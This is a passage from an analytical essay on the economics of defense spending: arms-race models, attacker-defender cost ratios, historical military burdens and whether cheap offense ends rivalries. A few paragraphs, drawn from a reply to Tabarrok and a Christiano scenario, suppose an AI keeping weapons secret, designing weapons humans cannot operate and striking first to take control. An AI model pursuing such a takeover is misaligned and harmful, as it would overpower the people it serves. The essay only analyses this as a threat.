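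### How well the equations fit

Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, a policy that resembled one of Richardson's equations. Richardson tested the equations on the budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. If both alliances have the same reaction and fatigue terms, the yearly increase in total spending should form a straight line when plotted against the total. It did, and according to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson himself was incredulous at how good the fit was. But the line passes through only four points, and Richardson noted that other wars had not followed arms races.

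Later tests were less encouraging. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms rivals and found that the two sides' spending was independent in most of them. Smith reports that most surveys of the literature find only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their spending between 1962 and 1997 looked like a stable pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down afterward, around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

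Even a close fit would not prove that rivals were reacting to each other. Smith points out that the same exponential growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both countries responding to a third. Results also depend on which exchange rate, measure of spending and other variables researchers use, so a researcher who tries enough combinations can find one that confirms what they already believed.

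The poor record weakens the claim that spending must spiral upward, but deterrence can be a recurring expense without a spiral. In Powell's model, states spend the same amount on it every year. The k in the example above is therefore an illustration, and nobody has established a value for it that could be used to forecast how cheaper attacks would affect defense budgets.

### Fixed attackers and defenders

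The models discussed so far let either side attack. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) instead makes one side the attacker and the other the defender. Each splits a fixed endowment between guns and butter. If the attacker wins, it keeps its own butter and takes all of the defender's. If the defender wins, each side keeps its own. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total guns, and a gun may take more resources for one side to produce than for the other.

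Write c_D for the defender's cost per gun and c_A for the attacker's. When the attacker is rich enough to buy all the guns it wants, the defender's security burden is

½ × (1 − 1/√(1 + 4c_D/c_A)).

The table gives both sides' spending when the defender has 100 units of resources.

| Attacker's cost per gun, relative to the defender's | Defender spends | Attacker spends | Defender's chance of winning |
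|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 14.6 | 12.1 | 83% |
| Equal | 27.6 | 17.1 | 62% |
| A quarter | 37.9 | 14.8 | 39% |
| A tenth | 42.2 | 11.4 | 27% |

As attack gets cheaper, the defender spends more on defense and is less safe. Its defense spending approaches half its resources but never exceeds that, which is also the limit in the simplest common-pool model. The attacker's spending eventually falls, because cheap guns let it threaten the defender for less.

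Whenever the attacker keeps some resources for butter, the defender spends more in total on guns. Whether it also has more guns depends on what each side pays per gun. Chowdhury and Topolyan's stated condition is that the defender's cost per gun is below three quarters of the attacker's, but their equations for each side's best choice require only that it be less than twice the attacker's. At equal costs, the equations hold when the defender buys 27.6 guns and the attacker 17.1, so a defender can be more heavily armed without a cost advantage. Earlier explanations of why defenders fight harder relied on loss aversion, meaning that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, or on the defender having to hold many places at once, but this model requires neither.

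An attacker spends its whole endowment on guns when it is too poor to buy as many as it would like. If guns cost both sides the same, this happens when the attacker's endowment is below about 17% of the defender's. For example, an attacker with 10 units facing a defender with 100 spends all 10 on guns, and the defender spends 23.2. A defender has more guns than an attacker that spends everything if the defender's endowment, divided by its cost per gun, is more than three times the attacker's. Chowdhury and Topolyan see this pattern in bandits, mercenaries and criminal hackers. They also apply it to Hamas, which in their account spent its own money mostly on rockets, training and tunnels while foreign donors paid for much of Gaza's civilian needs.

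Chowdhury and Topolyan apply the case of the heavily armed defender to Ukraine. Its military spending rose from an average of 2.7% of output in 2017–2020 to 34% in 2024, when Russia spent 7.1%. They suggest that efficient use of resources, perhaps due to strong international support, gave Ukraine the equivalent of a cost advantage. The percentages show a large gap in burden, but they fit the model only loosely. In the model, an attacker that still produces butter, as Russia does, should spend less in total than the defender, but Russia spent $149 billion, more than twice Ukraine's $64.7 billion. Foreign military aid might close part of that difference. The wider costs of the war are as lopsided as the military budgets. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite an estimate that over six years the war costs Ukraine $386 billion, or 193% of a year's output, and Russia $1.69 trillion.

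### From a permanent cost to a falling share

Equal defense burdens leave resource shares unchanged, however heavy the burdens are, so no one falls behind in the example of Fearon's feedback or in the symmetric version of Richardson's equations. In Jackson and Morelli's model, the two countries spend different amounts in any one year. But if they are alike, they choose from the same range of arms levels each year, so neither falls steadily behind.

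The result changes if only one of the two states would ever attack. In the example with a B of 8, if one state has no interest in conquest and its rival knows this, the rival needs no arms for protection. Peace is then worth the full 100 to the rival, and the peaceful state can deter it with only 3.2 units of arms. There is no feedback, because the rival doesn't arm in response. Being known to be peaceful makes the state richer in the short run, since it spends 3.2% of its output on arms instead of 10%. But its rival now spends nothing, so the peaceful state loses share in the long run. If that gap persisted, its share would fall from 50% to 46% after a century at a 5% return, or to 28% at a 30% return.

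Fearon's 2011 draft reaches a similar result for weapons that last. He pairs a state that seeks only security with a "greedy" one that values conquest for its own sake. The security seeker arms more on average because it needs weapons to deter its rival, while the greedy state has no reason to build an army it will never be able to use. This supports the idea that peaceful states can bear an expense that aggressors avoid. But the gap is small, because the race ends as soon as the security seeker builds in a period when its rival does not, which leaves it one unit ahead. If weapons never wear out, this is a one-time loss that does not compound. With the upkeep costs used earlier, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point a year.

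Richardson's equations produce a gap between two countries' burdens if their constants differ. If fatigue is 0.2 and grievance is 0.5 points for both, but one country reacts to its rival with a strength of 0.15 and the other with 0.05, their burdens settle at 5.4% and 3.8%. That difference is close to the present gap between the United States and China, and a gap of that size erodes a lead very slowly. A bigger gap can arise between countries of unequal size, because the same spending is a heavier burden for the smaller one, whether or not it is peaceful.

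The model with fixed roles has the largest gaps, and they widen as attack gets cheaper. If both sides have 100 units, the defender's burden exceeds the attacker's by 2.5 percentage points when the attacker's guns cost four times as much, by 10.6 points at equal costs, and by 31 points when they cost a tenth as much. However, the attacker never stops attacking in this model, so these gaps don't measure the expense of keeping peace. On average, the defender loses as much output to seizure as it spends on guns. At equal costs and a 5% return, the burden gap alone would lower the ratio of the defender's resources to the attacker's by about 0.5% in the first year, compared with 3.3% when seizures are included. These figures are also high because the attacker can take everything the defender produces.

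A small raider spends a larger share of its resources on guns than the defender does, since it spends everything it has on them and lives on what it takes. The defender falls behind most clearly relative to third parties that nobody threatens. A defender that faces raiders a tenth of its size spends 23% of its output on guns and loses another 23% to the raiders on average. At a 5% return, the spending on guns alone would halve its size relative to an unthreatened group in 60 years, and the spending and seizures together would do so in 30.

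## The view that the burden levels off and falls on rivals alike

A defender that spends 23% of its output on guns keeps falling further behind an unthreatened group only if that percentage stays the same as the defender grows. If the cost of staying safe rises more slowly than output, the percentage falls and the defender eventually stops losing share. Rivals that spend similar percentages of output on defense also lose little share to each other. The argument that defense does not erode shares depends on showing that at least one of these conditions holds.

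### Bills that grow more slowly than the group

Suppose a group produces 100 units a year, spends 5 of them on protection, and still grows by 3% a year. If protection spending stays at 5 units, the security burden falls from 5% of output to 1.1% after 50 years and 0.3% after a century.

A fixed bill can take only a limited amount of share. Write b for the bill and Y₀ for the group's output at the start. If the group reinvests everything else at a return of r, its output after t years is

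Y = b + (Y₀ − b) × e^(rt).

Without the bill it would be Y₀ × e^(rt), so the ratio of the two approaches 1 − b/Y₀. A starting burden of 5% eventually leaves the group 5% smaller than it would have been, and the gap then stays at 5%. A higher return makes the loss happen sooner but doesn't make it larger.

If the bill also grows, but at a rate g well below r, the eventual loss is the starting burden multiplied by r/(r − g). The table applies this formula to the earlier 90–10 split between A and B, with starting burdens of 20% and 5% and a return of 5%.

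| How fast both bills grow | A's share after 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88% | 88% |
| 2.5% a year | 86% | 86% |
| In step with output | 81% | 49% |

In models of arming, spending on a fight over a prize of fixed value, such as an oil field, stays the same however rich the two sides become, whereas spending to protect output that a rival could seize grows in proportion to total output.

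A raider that stays the same size is an intermediate case. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, a defender with 100 units spends 23% of them on guns when the raider has 10 units. After 50 years of 3% growth, the defender has 438 units and spends 13%, and after a century it spends 7%. Its total spending still rises, roughly with the square root of its wealth, because it has more to lose. But if the raider's 10 units buy 3% more guns each year, the defender's burden never falls below 23%.

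The cost of defense is most likely to be fixed when one solution protects everything. A secure program costs the same to write whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The number of missile submarines a country needs for nuclear deterrence depends on how well its enemies can find and destroy them, and hardly at all on the country's wealth. The cost of guards and air defenses can grow with the economy, because each new factory or power station may need its own.

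### A thousand years of armies

If defense costs were generally fixed, military burdens should have shrunk as countries grew rich. *The rise and fall of armies* (Adams, 2025) combines estimates of army sizes in ten European countries over a thousand years with data on soldiers and military spending for up to 146 countries between 1816 and 2007. The older estimates cover only wartime armies, so Adams multiplied them by a constant to match the modern series in the years they overlap. The share of the population serving in armies rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early 20th century, and has fallen since.

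Adams explains this with a version of the common-pool model in which people must first feed themselves and countries can fight with either soldiers or equipment. In a poor country, people spend most of their income on food, which leaves little for war. As workers become more productive, food takes a smaller share of income and military spending rises. Soldiers also become more expensive compared with equipment, so armies replace people with machines. In the long run, the share of people in the army falls toward zero, while military spending settles at θ/2 of output, the same burden as in the simplest model of two equal groups.

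For example, suppose all output beyond food is contestable. If food takes 90% of income, two equal countries each spend half of the remaining tenth on war, a burden of 5%. The burden rises to 25% when food takes half of income, and levels off near 50% as food's share approaches zero. Growth does not reduce the burden, because a richer country has more to lose and faces a richer enemy. In this model, the countries' shares are protected because the two are alike and carry the same burden.

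The spending data only partly support the prediction that burdens level off. Adams found that among countries at war, the situation the model describes, the military's share of output rises more slowly or starts to fall as income per person grows. The data as a whole don't show this pattern, and Adams concludes that the long-run trend in spending shares is unclear.

Adams also finds that a country's burden falls as it outgrows its opponents. Among countries with the same income per person, 1% more output relative to opponents goes with a military share that is 0.10% to 0.14% lower. Doubling relative output would lower a burden of 5% to about 4.6%. This effect is much weaker than in the basic common-pool model, where the share falls by 0.5% for near-equals. It also nearly vanishes if the comparison ignores income per person.

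These estimates imply that larger groups spend a smaller fraction of their output on their militaries than smaller opponents do. If one of two opponents is nine times as large as the other and the smaller one spends 5% of its output on its military, the larger would spend about 3%. This difference would slowly increase the larger one's share of resources, whether it was the peaceful side or the aggressor.

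In a version of the model where the two countries face each other repeatedly, faster growth lowers the burden and can remove it. Suppose all output is contestable and neither country has any arms. A surprise attack doubles the attacker's income for one period, but as punishment both countries earn nothing for the next two. If each country values next period's income at x times this period's, peace is worth 1 + x + x² over the three periods and attacking is worth 2. Neither attacks if x is at least 0.62. Faster growth raises x because there is more future income to lose.

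This is encouraging for a world of very rapid growth, but the threat of punishment works only if the victim can still carry it out. In the model, a country that loses all its output in one period returns to full strength in the next.

### World military spending since 1960

World military spending fell from 6% of output in 1960 to 2.2% in 2017, according to the website HumanProgress. The think tank PPI gives figures above 6% for the 1960s and between 3.8% and 4.5% for the 1970s and 1980s. The burden has since begun to rise again. SIPRI puts it at 2.2% in 2016, 2.4% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2025. The 2025 figure is the highest since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). The early figures are less reliable because SIPRI, according to Our World in Data, lacks the Soviet data needed for a world total before 1988.

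The decline shows that decades of improving weapons need not keep raising the burden. It is weaker evidence that growth dilutes the burden. The burden fell by about a third from its 1960s level during the Cold War, which fits that idea. But the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office finds that it nearly halved from its 1970–90 peak after the Soviet Union collapsed. That part of the fall came from the end of a rivalry, and it could reverse if a new rivalry of similar intensity began.

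Military spending in individual countries looks more proportional to output. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* reports that Sweden, Brazil and Switzerland spent close to 1% of output on their militaries, about the same share as at the start of the 20th century, although all three had become far richer. By 2025, Brazil spent 1.1% and Switzerland 0.8%, but Sweden's share had risen to 2.5%.

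An earlier version of the same Our World in Data article gave some support to the idea that military spending per person is fixed. It found that, adjusted for inflation, spending per person had stayed roughly constant since 1960. However, Vision of Humanity (2024) reports that this figure has risen since the end of the Cold War. Total military spending grew by 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, faster than population or output.

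Defense burdens can also rise suddenly. Global Issues' *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) reports an analysis of large military buildups in 164 countries since the Second World War, which found that they typically last nearly three years and raise defense spending by 2.7 percentage points of output. Members of NATO, the Western military alliance, would need an increase of about that size to reach their target of 5% of output by 2035. If the increase became permanent and a group outside the alliance did not match it, the gap in burdens would halve the alliance's size relative to that group in about 500 years, assuming a 5% return.

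A world average cannot show whether the burden falls equally on rivals. The next table compares five pairs of rivals using SIPRI's figures for 2025, several of which are estimates. The last column shows how long the gap between each pair's burdens would take on its own, at a 5% return, to halve the first country's economy relative to the second's.

| Countries | Burdens | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
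| Taiwan and China | 2.1% and 1.7% | 3,500 |
| Pakistan and India | 2.9% and 2.3% | 2,300 |
| Greece and Türkiye | 3.0% and 1.9% | 1,300 |
| Israel and Iran | 7.8% and 2.1% | 240 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 40% and 7.5% | 43 |

The gaps in the first three pairs are so small that they would take many centuries to matter. In every pair except Israel and Iran, the country with the smaller economy has the heavier burden, which matches the direction Adams found. But a gap that is small in peacetime may not stay small in war. In 2016, Ukraine's burden was 3.7%, lighter than Russia's 5.4%.

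SIPRI's *Military expenditure* gives an average burden of 4.4% in 2024 for countries in major or high-intensity armed conflicts, well above the world figure. Such comparisons depend on imperfect data. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement errors in military spending data threaten the validity of existing findings.

### Why attackers also have to defend

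Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* gives a reason to expect new weapons to burden rivals alike. Since the 1970s, computing has become about ten million times cheaper, and the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but Tabarrok sees no matching surge in damage from cyberattacks or biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. War deaths per person varied greatly over that period, but he finds almost no long-run trend.

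His tentative explanation is that every attacker must also defend itself. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore threatens those who use it as well as their victims. Rivals also copy each other's weapons, which strengthens the effect. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a published reply, agrees that states have had difficulty keeping new technologies secret, so a state that invents a powerful weapon should expect to face it sooner or later. Both sides' burdens may then rise without the gap between them widening.

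According to Tabarrok's essay, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020. That was faster than the economy as a whole, but he considers it in line with the growing share of the economy that is online. The figure is therefore consistent with defense spending that grows in proportion to what it protects.

War deaths, however, are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. According to the reply to Tabarrok, strong defenses can prolong wars and so increase deaths, as in the First World War. Its suggested alternative is territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly held less than 1%. The most powerful groups' share of land has therefore grown over the long run, even if death rates show no trend.

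Readers of Tabarrok's essay gave encryption as a case where the balance did change. A few centuries ago, a single hired expert had a fair chance of breaking a rival's code. In the Second World War, the same task took teams of exceptional mathematicians, and even they could fail. Later, free software gave ordinary people encryption that even governments struggled to break. One reader argued that without this shift toward defenders, much less of the economy would have moved online. The damage from hacking might still have looked small, because people would not have put valuable things online without a way to protect them.

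Low losses are therefore compatible with both weak defenses and expensive ones. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to kill a president from a distance, and bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. As a result, spending on protection rose instead of the number of presidents killed. If defenders usually adapt in this way, we can infer little about the security burden from stable death rates, since the burden is the cost of adapting.

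Copying keeps burdens equal only when both sides are vulnerable to the same weapon. The reply to Tabarrok argues that an AI that no longer needed human workers might not share its victims' dependence on biological processes such as breathing. Suppose protection against a new weapon costs 10% of output. Two human rivals would both spend that much and keep their shares. If one side is immune, the other spends 10 percentage points more of its output on protection, and at a return of 30% the vulnerable side's relative size halves in 23 years.

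An AI could also delay copying by keeping a weapon secret, relying on science that humans do not easily understand, or designing weapons that humans cannot operate. Even a brief advantage might be enough if it let the AI take control before humans could respond.

### When more spending favors the defender

The balance between offense and defense can also shift when both sides have more of the same weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth in both sides' forces often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

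Their model of an invasion shows why. A border has ten points where an attacker might try to break through, and at most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each. Defenders have cover, so each unit can stop two units of attackers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as possible.

| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
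|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When forces are small, the attacker can find thinly held points, and a larger army lets it exploit more of them. The defender closes these gaps as it adds troops. Once the defender has five units, even an attacker with unlimited troops can't get through, because the attacker can bring only one unit to each point and the defenders there can stop it.

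Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany attacked where the line did not reach. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so the defense might have done notably better if both countries had been twice as rich.

The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. First, a fully defended point must withstand the strongest attack that can reach it. Second, the defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. Third, at lower spending, there must be gaps for the attacker to exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point. In a second model, Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for undiscovered software flaws, provided that defenders can eventually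 find flaws faster than new code adds them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because a defender cannot surround a target with a solid wall of interceptors. In the model Garfinkel and Dafoe use for this case, if each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile and every surviving missile hits, then A missiles against D interceptors produce

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

hits. With P at 80%, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce 20. To keep the number at two, the defender would need about 243 interceptors against a hundred missiles. The attacker's force has grown tenfold and the defender's bill 24-fold, so growth on both sides makes the defender's position steadily worse.

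Even when all four conditions hold, a group must survive the stage in which extra spending favors attackers, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do not estimate how long that stage lasts. The number of points to defend also matters. Five units protect ten points whether the country produces 100 units a year or 1,000, so if the number of points stays the same, the cost of a saturated defense takes a smaller share of output as the country grows. But each additional point needs another half unit. If a country adds ports, power stations and computer systems in proportion to its wealth, and each gives attackers a new way in, the cost grows as fast as output and the burden stays the same.

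## The view that strong offense ends the expense by ending the rivalry

A defender can wait for extra spending to turn in its favor only if it survives until then. When attacking takes few enough resources, one rival may defeat the others before that happens, leaving the winner with nobody to arm against. On this view, the security burden lasts only until one rival wins or the rivals pool their power. Trager develops the argument with Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe by extending Fearon's model of deterrence to cover war as well as peace.

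### From armed peace to decisive war

As in Fearon's model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. If neither attacks, they split the issues in dispute. A war eliminates one state, and the winner takes everything and never needs to arm again.

Write s for the strength of offense, meaning the number of defending units of arms that one attacking unit can match in an even fight. An attacker with A units of arms beats a defender with D units with probability

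sA/(sA + D).

Offense has the advantage when s is above 1, and defense has it when s is below 1.

Trager and colleagues begin with a version in which the states cannot choose their arms. Peace is then the only stable outcome if defense is strong enough, and war is the only one if offense is strong enough. Between these extremes, offense can have the advantage without either state being willing to attack a peaceful neighbor. Peace is then stable, but so is a war in which each state attacks because it expects the other to. If defense has the advantage but winning is very valuable, each state would most like its rival to attack. The German general Erich von Falkenhayn planned the 1916 Battle of Verdun hoping to draw the French into attacking German guns.

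The main results assume that the states choose how much to arm. Suppose each produces 100 units per period, and the disputed issues are worth another 50. Both value the next period half as much as the present one, so a period lasts about 14 years at a discount rate of 5% a year. The winner of a war gets the disputed 50 units at once and the loser's 100 from the next period on, but loses 10 units per period to war damage. The table shows what the model's equations imply for these values. Welfare is the present value of what the two states can expect to receive, scaled so that unarmed peace equals 100.

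| Strength of offense (s) | Outcome | Each state's spending on arms | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 2% of output, every period | 98 |
| 0.25 | Peace | 6%, every period | 95 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 19%, every period | 85 |
| 1 | War | 70%, once | 68 |
| 4 | War | 45%, once | 78 |
| 10 | War | 23%, once | 87 |

As offense grows stronger relative to defense, deterrence takes more arms and peace is worth less. At an s of about 0.58, each state spends 35% of its output on arms, and beyond that no amount of arms keeps the peace. Welfare is lowest when offense and defense are equally strong and rises again as offense strengthens further, which gives the U shape that Trager and colleagues consider their main result. They assume that states keep the peace whenever they can, so their curve does not cover wars that start only from mutual fear.

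### Why arms matter most in the middle

When two equally armed states fight, adding 1% to one side's arms raises its chance of winning by s/(1 + s)² percentage points. That is 0.25 points when offense and defense are balanced, but only 0.08 points if either has a tenfold advantage. States therefore arm most heavily for a war in which neither offense nor defense has an advantage.

Trager and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon's campaigns. Central Europe had good roads and rich farmland that could feed an army on the move, so attackers did well there. Napoleon invaded Austria in 1805 with the 210,000 men he already had and occupied Vienna in just over two months. A year later he attacked Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, which favored the defender. To invade it, Napoleon spent half of 1812 building supply routes and an army of 685,000,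 most of whom died, deserted or were captured.

Strong offense may also shorten wars. In the last version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(1 + s). The average war then takes (1 + s)/s operations: 11 if defense has a tenfold advantage, two at balance and 1.1 if offense has a tenfold advantage. Shorter wars matter most for very patient states. These states put everything they have into a war for the future, however strong offense is, so stronger offense does not reduce their spending on arms. They still save because their wars are shorter, and this saving is enough to preserve the U shape. However, Trager and colleagues assumed the stalemate formula and did not estimate it from real wars.

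A big enough jump in offense can therefore raise average welfare by replacing an expensive peace with a quick war. In the table, raising s from 0.5 to 10 raises average welfare from 85 to 87. This result requires that the war do little damage and that the conquered territory be worth a lot to the conqueror. Trager and colleagues' illustrative values do not meet that condition. With those values, the winner gets only half the value of the loser's output and loses half of one state's output to damage every period. Even an overwhelming offense would then improve on peace only if deterrence took more than 47.5% of output, but under their equations peace breaks down when deterrence takes about 27%.

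### Victories not worth winning

All these results assume that a state would rather fight a war it was certain to win than stay at peace. Trager and colleagues call a victory Pyrrhic if the state would rather stay at peace. In the example, this happens when the winner loses more than 75 units per period to war damage. Neither state then attacks even an unarmed neighbor, so neither needs arms, however strong offense is.

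Nuclear weapons may put many countries in this position today. Nine countries have them, and several have promised to protect allies. If victory over such countries is Pyrrhic, better cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons would not make attacking them worthwhile. But this protection lasts only while the victim can strike back, so a weapon that could destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once, or a working missile defense, would remove it. The model also leaves out accidental nuclear war, harm to other countries and the temptation to attack a rival before its arsenal is ready.

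### Japan and China

The main historical evidence comes from two periods of warring states. From about 1467, Japan split into hundreds of small states under warlords. Their armies were temporary alliances of small bands, and networks of castles made territory hard to conquer. In the late 16th century, three successive leaders built permanent professional armies. One of them, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, used siege cannons to take castles quickly, usually with few casualties. Tokugawa Ieyasu finished unifying Japan in 1600, and more than 250 largely peaceful years followed.

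China's warring-states period lasted from 475 to 221 BC. Fortifications were almost impregnable at first, but armies later acquired battering rams, catapults and rolling towers. The state of Qin then conquered its six rivals in nine years. Its emperor announced in an inscription that people would never need to take up arms again. But his dynasty fell within two decades, and lasting prosperity came under its successor, the Han.

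Both cases fit the theory, but both come from periods that ended in unification, and better offense does not always lead to unification. Siege cannons also made Europe's medieval walls vulnerable in the 15th century, but Italian architects responded with a new kind of fortress that offset the cannons' advantage, and Europe stayed divided. Whether strong offense ends a rivalry thus depends on whether attackers can win before defenders adapt. Trager and colleagues make a similar comparison between France in 1940, which fell before it could learn from its mistakes, and the Soviet Union in 1941, which had enough territory to lose battles and still improve its defenses.

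Unification also does not necessarily end the expense at once. Hideyoshi had subdued his rivals in Japan by 1590, which left him with a quarter of a million experienced soldiers and no enemies at home. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a six-year war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

Trager and colleagues also cite that invasion as a caution, along with wars such as Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914, Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980. In each case the attackers expected a quick victory and got years of attrition. Leaders have often overestimated s, and a government that believes s is 10 when it is really 1 starts a war at the bottom of the U, where wars are most wasteful.

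Federation would avoid the war altogether. Alexander Hamilton and John Jay argued in the *Federalist Papers* that separate American states would fight one another and have to maintain expensive armies, and that a union would prevent both. Trager and colleagues prefer federation to conquest, but note that rivals often cannot federate, because neither can trust the other to honor a power-sharing agreement or because their people want separate countries. They also do not recommend conquering the world, because oceans and mountains still favor defenders and a bad regime is harder to remove once it controls everything.

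### Average welfare and the loser's share

The U-shaped curve shows the average welfare of the two states, which can fare very differently. When s is 10, average welfare is 87, but the winner gets 143 and the loser gets 31, all from consumption before its defeat. When s is 0.5, the two states remain in an armed peace, and each gets 85 and keeps half of all resources. War therefore raises average welfare only from 85 to 87 and leaves the loser with no resources. A federation could end the arming and let each side keep its half, provided that its terms protect the weaker members.

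A peaceful state also has worse odds than average. In the model, the two states have equal chances when offense is strong because both attack at once. A state that never strikes first wins with probability 1/(1 + s), which is 20% when s is 4 and 9% when s is 10.

A large lead in resources gives only limited protection. If s is 10, an attacker with a ninth of the defender's arms wins 53% of the time. In Christiano's 99-to-1 world, if both sides armed in proportion to their resources and s were 99, an AI that struck first would have an even chance of winning. Strong offense therefore frees peaceful groups from defense spending only if they win or join a union that protects them.

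### Cheap weapons and concentrated power

When many people can afford the weapons, winning a single war may not end the rivalry. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone would then have to stop most people from getting the weapons. Its premises are that advanced AI could help people design cheap and extremely destructive weapons, and that training an AI of any given ability gets cheaper every year.

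Defenders would have to prepare for every possible weapon, because an attacker could choose the one they were least prepared for. Releasing two pathogens at once, for example, would be much cheaper than preparing for several pandemics. The post therefore argues that defensive acceleration, the plan to develop protective technology faster than weapons, is unlikely to work if everyone has powerful AI. It concludes that whoever gets such AI first, probably the United States and China, would have to keep others from building their own. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and other peaceful purposes, under restrictions.

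This would pool power without a war between the leading states, but it would not end the expense. As training costs fell, the authority would have to police more and more potential builders. Policing is itself a security burden. Even if everyone shared it equally, the authority would be strong enough to take whatever it wanted.

The post argues that most people might still live well. AI could make goods so plentiful that supporting everyone would take only a small fraction of the rulers' wealth, and even a few generous rulers could use their own weapons to deter the others from harming the public. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) goes further and argues that one person in secure control of a superintelligent AI would probably become kinder over time, since much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear of rivals, bad information and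 the need for other people's labor. Herd still puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, and would rather slow AI development than take that risk.

Herd's historical argument gives little reason to trust a future ruler. It suggests that many rulers did terrible things when they stood to gain, and a ruler with no rivals could still want obedience, admiration or control over how others live. A reader of the LessWrong post similarly objected that the urge to dominate is often stronger than the urge to help. In this reader's account, ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap weapons protect them from their rulers. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from stronger countries, but its citizens have no comparable protection from that government.

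Firearms are at best a partial explanation for political freedom. China had gunpowder by the 9th century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. Weapons that let citizens resist a government may also differ greatly from weapons that let one person kill millions. Still, the objection is right that a disarmed group could spend nothing on its military but would keep its share of resources only as long as the rulers allowed.

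## Whether military spending slows a country's growth

The share formula depends on the assumption that every dollar spent on defense comes out of investment. Defense spending slows growth less if part of it comes out of consumption, and not at all if all of it does. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether military spending slows growth, and they still disagree.

### What defense spending displaces

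Let f be the part of each dollar of defense spending that comes out of investment, with the rest coming out of consumption. If a group would invest the fraction i of its output in a world without threats, its resources grow at

r(i − fm).

The original formula is the case where i and f both equal 1. If groups A and B have the same r, i and f, the ratio of A's resources to B's grows at

−rf(m_A − m_B).

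The table uses the earlier example, in which A starts with 90% of all resources and a burden of 20%, and B starts with 10% and a burden of 5%.

| Part of defense spending that comes out of investment (f) | A's share after 300 years at a 5% return | A's share after 100 years at a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 75% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

Countries invest roughly a quarter of their output. If they pay for defense by cutting investment and consumption in equal proportion, f is about 0.25 and the erosion takes four times as long. If military spending leads firms to invest more, f is negative and the group with the heavier burden gains share.

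In today's economies, the loss may not compound even if f is 1. In the textbook model of an economy where machines need workers and capital earns about a third of income, output per worker settles at a level proportional to the square root of the investment rate. Suppose A and B would each invest 25% of output without any threat. If their burdens come entirely out of investment (f = 1), A invests 5% and B invests 20%, so the ratio of A's output to B's eventually falls by half. A's share of total output drops from 90% to 82% and stays there. If f is 0.25, it drops only to 89%.

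### Borrowed money and scarce engineers

How much investment a military buildup displaces depends partly on how the government pays for it. In *Defense Spending*, a study for the IMF, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) identified 215 defense booms since 1946. They count a boom when a two-year average of defense spending rises by at least one percentage point of output, and it ends when spending falls as a share of output. Governments borrow about two thirds of the extra money. Within three years of a boom's start, public debt rises by about 7 percentage points of output on average, and by 14 points in wartime.

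Heavy government borrowing can make credit scarcer for firms. Balima and colleagues looked for this effect in data on more than 4.6 million firms in 41 countries between 1995 and 2023. A firm that cannot easily borrow has to invest out of its own cash, so a close link between cash flow and investment suggests that credit is tight. The link weakened during military spending booms that did not raise public debt, and in defense-related industries it disappeared. It grew stronger during booms that raised public debt, which suggests that the borrowing crowded out private investment.

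Taxes fall more heavily on consumption, so a tax-financed buildup should have a lower f. *Guns and Butter*, by Marzian and Trebesch, examines 114 military booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. The German science news service idw reports that tax revenues were still 20% to 30% above their original level more than a decade after a rearmament began. The cost may therefore shift from investment to consumption as taxes replace borrowing, although higher tax rates can also discourage work and saving.

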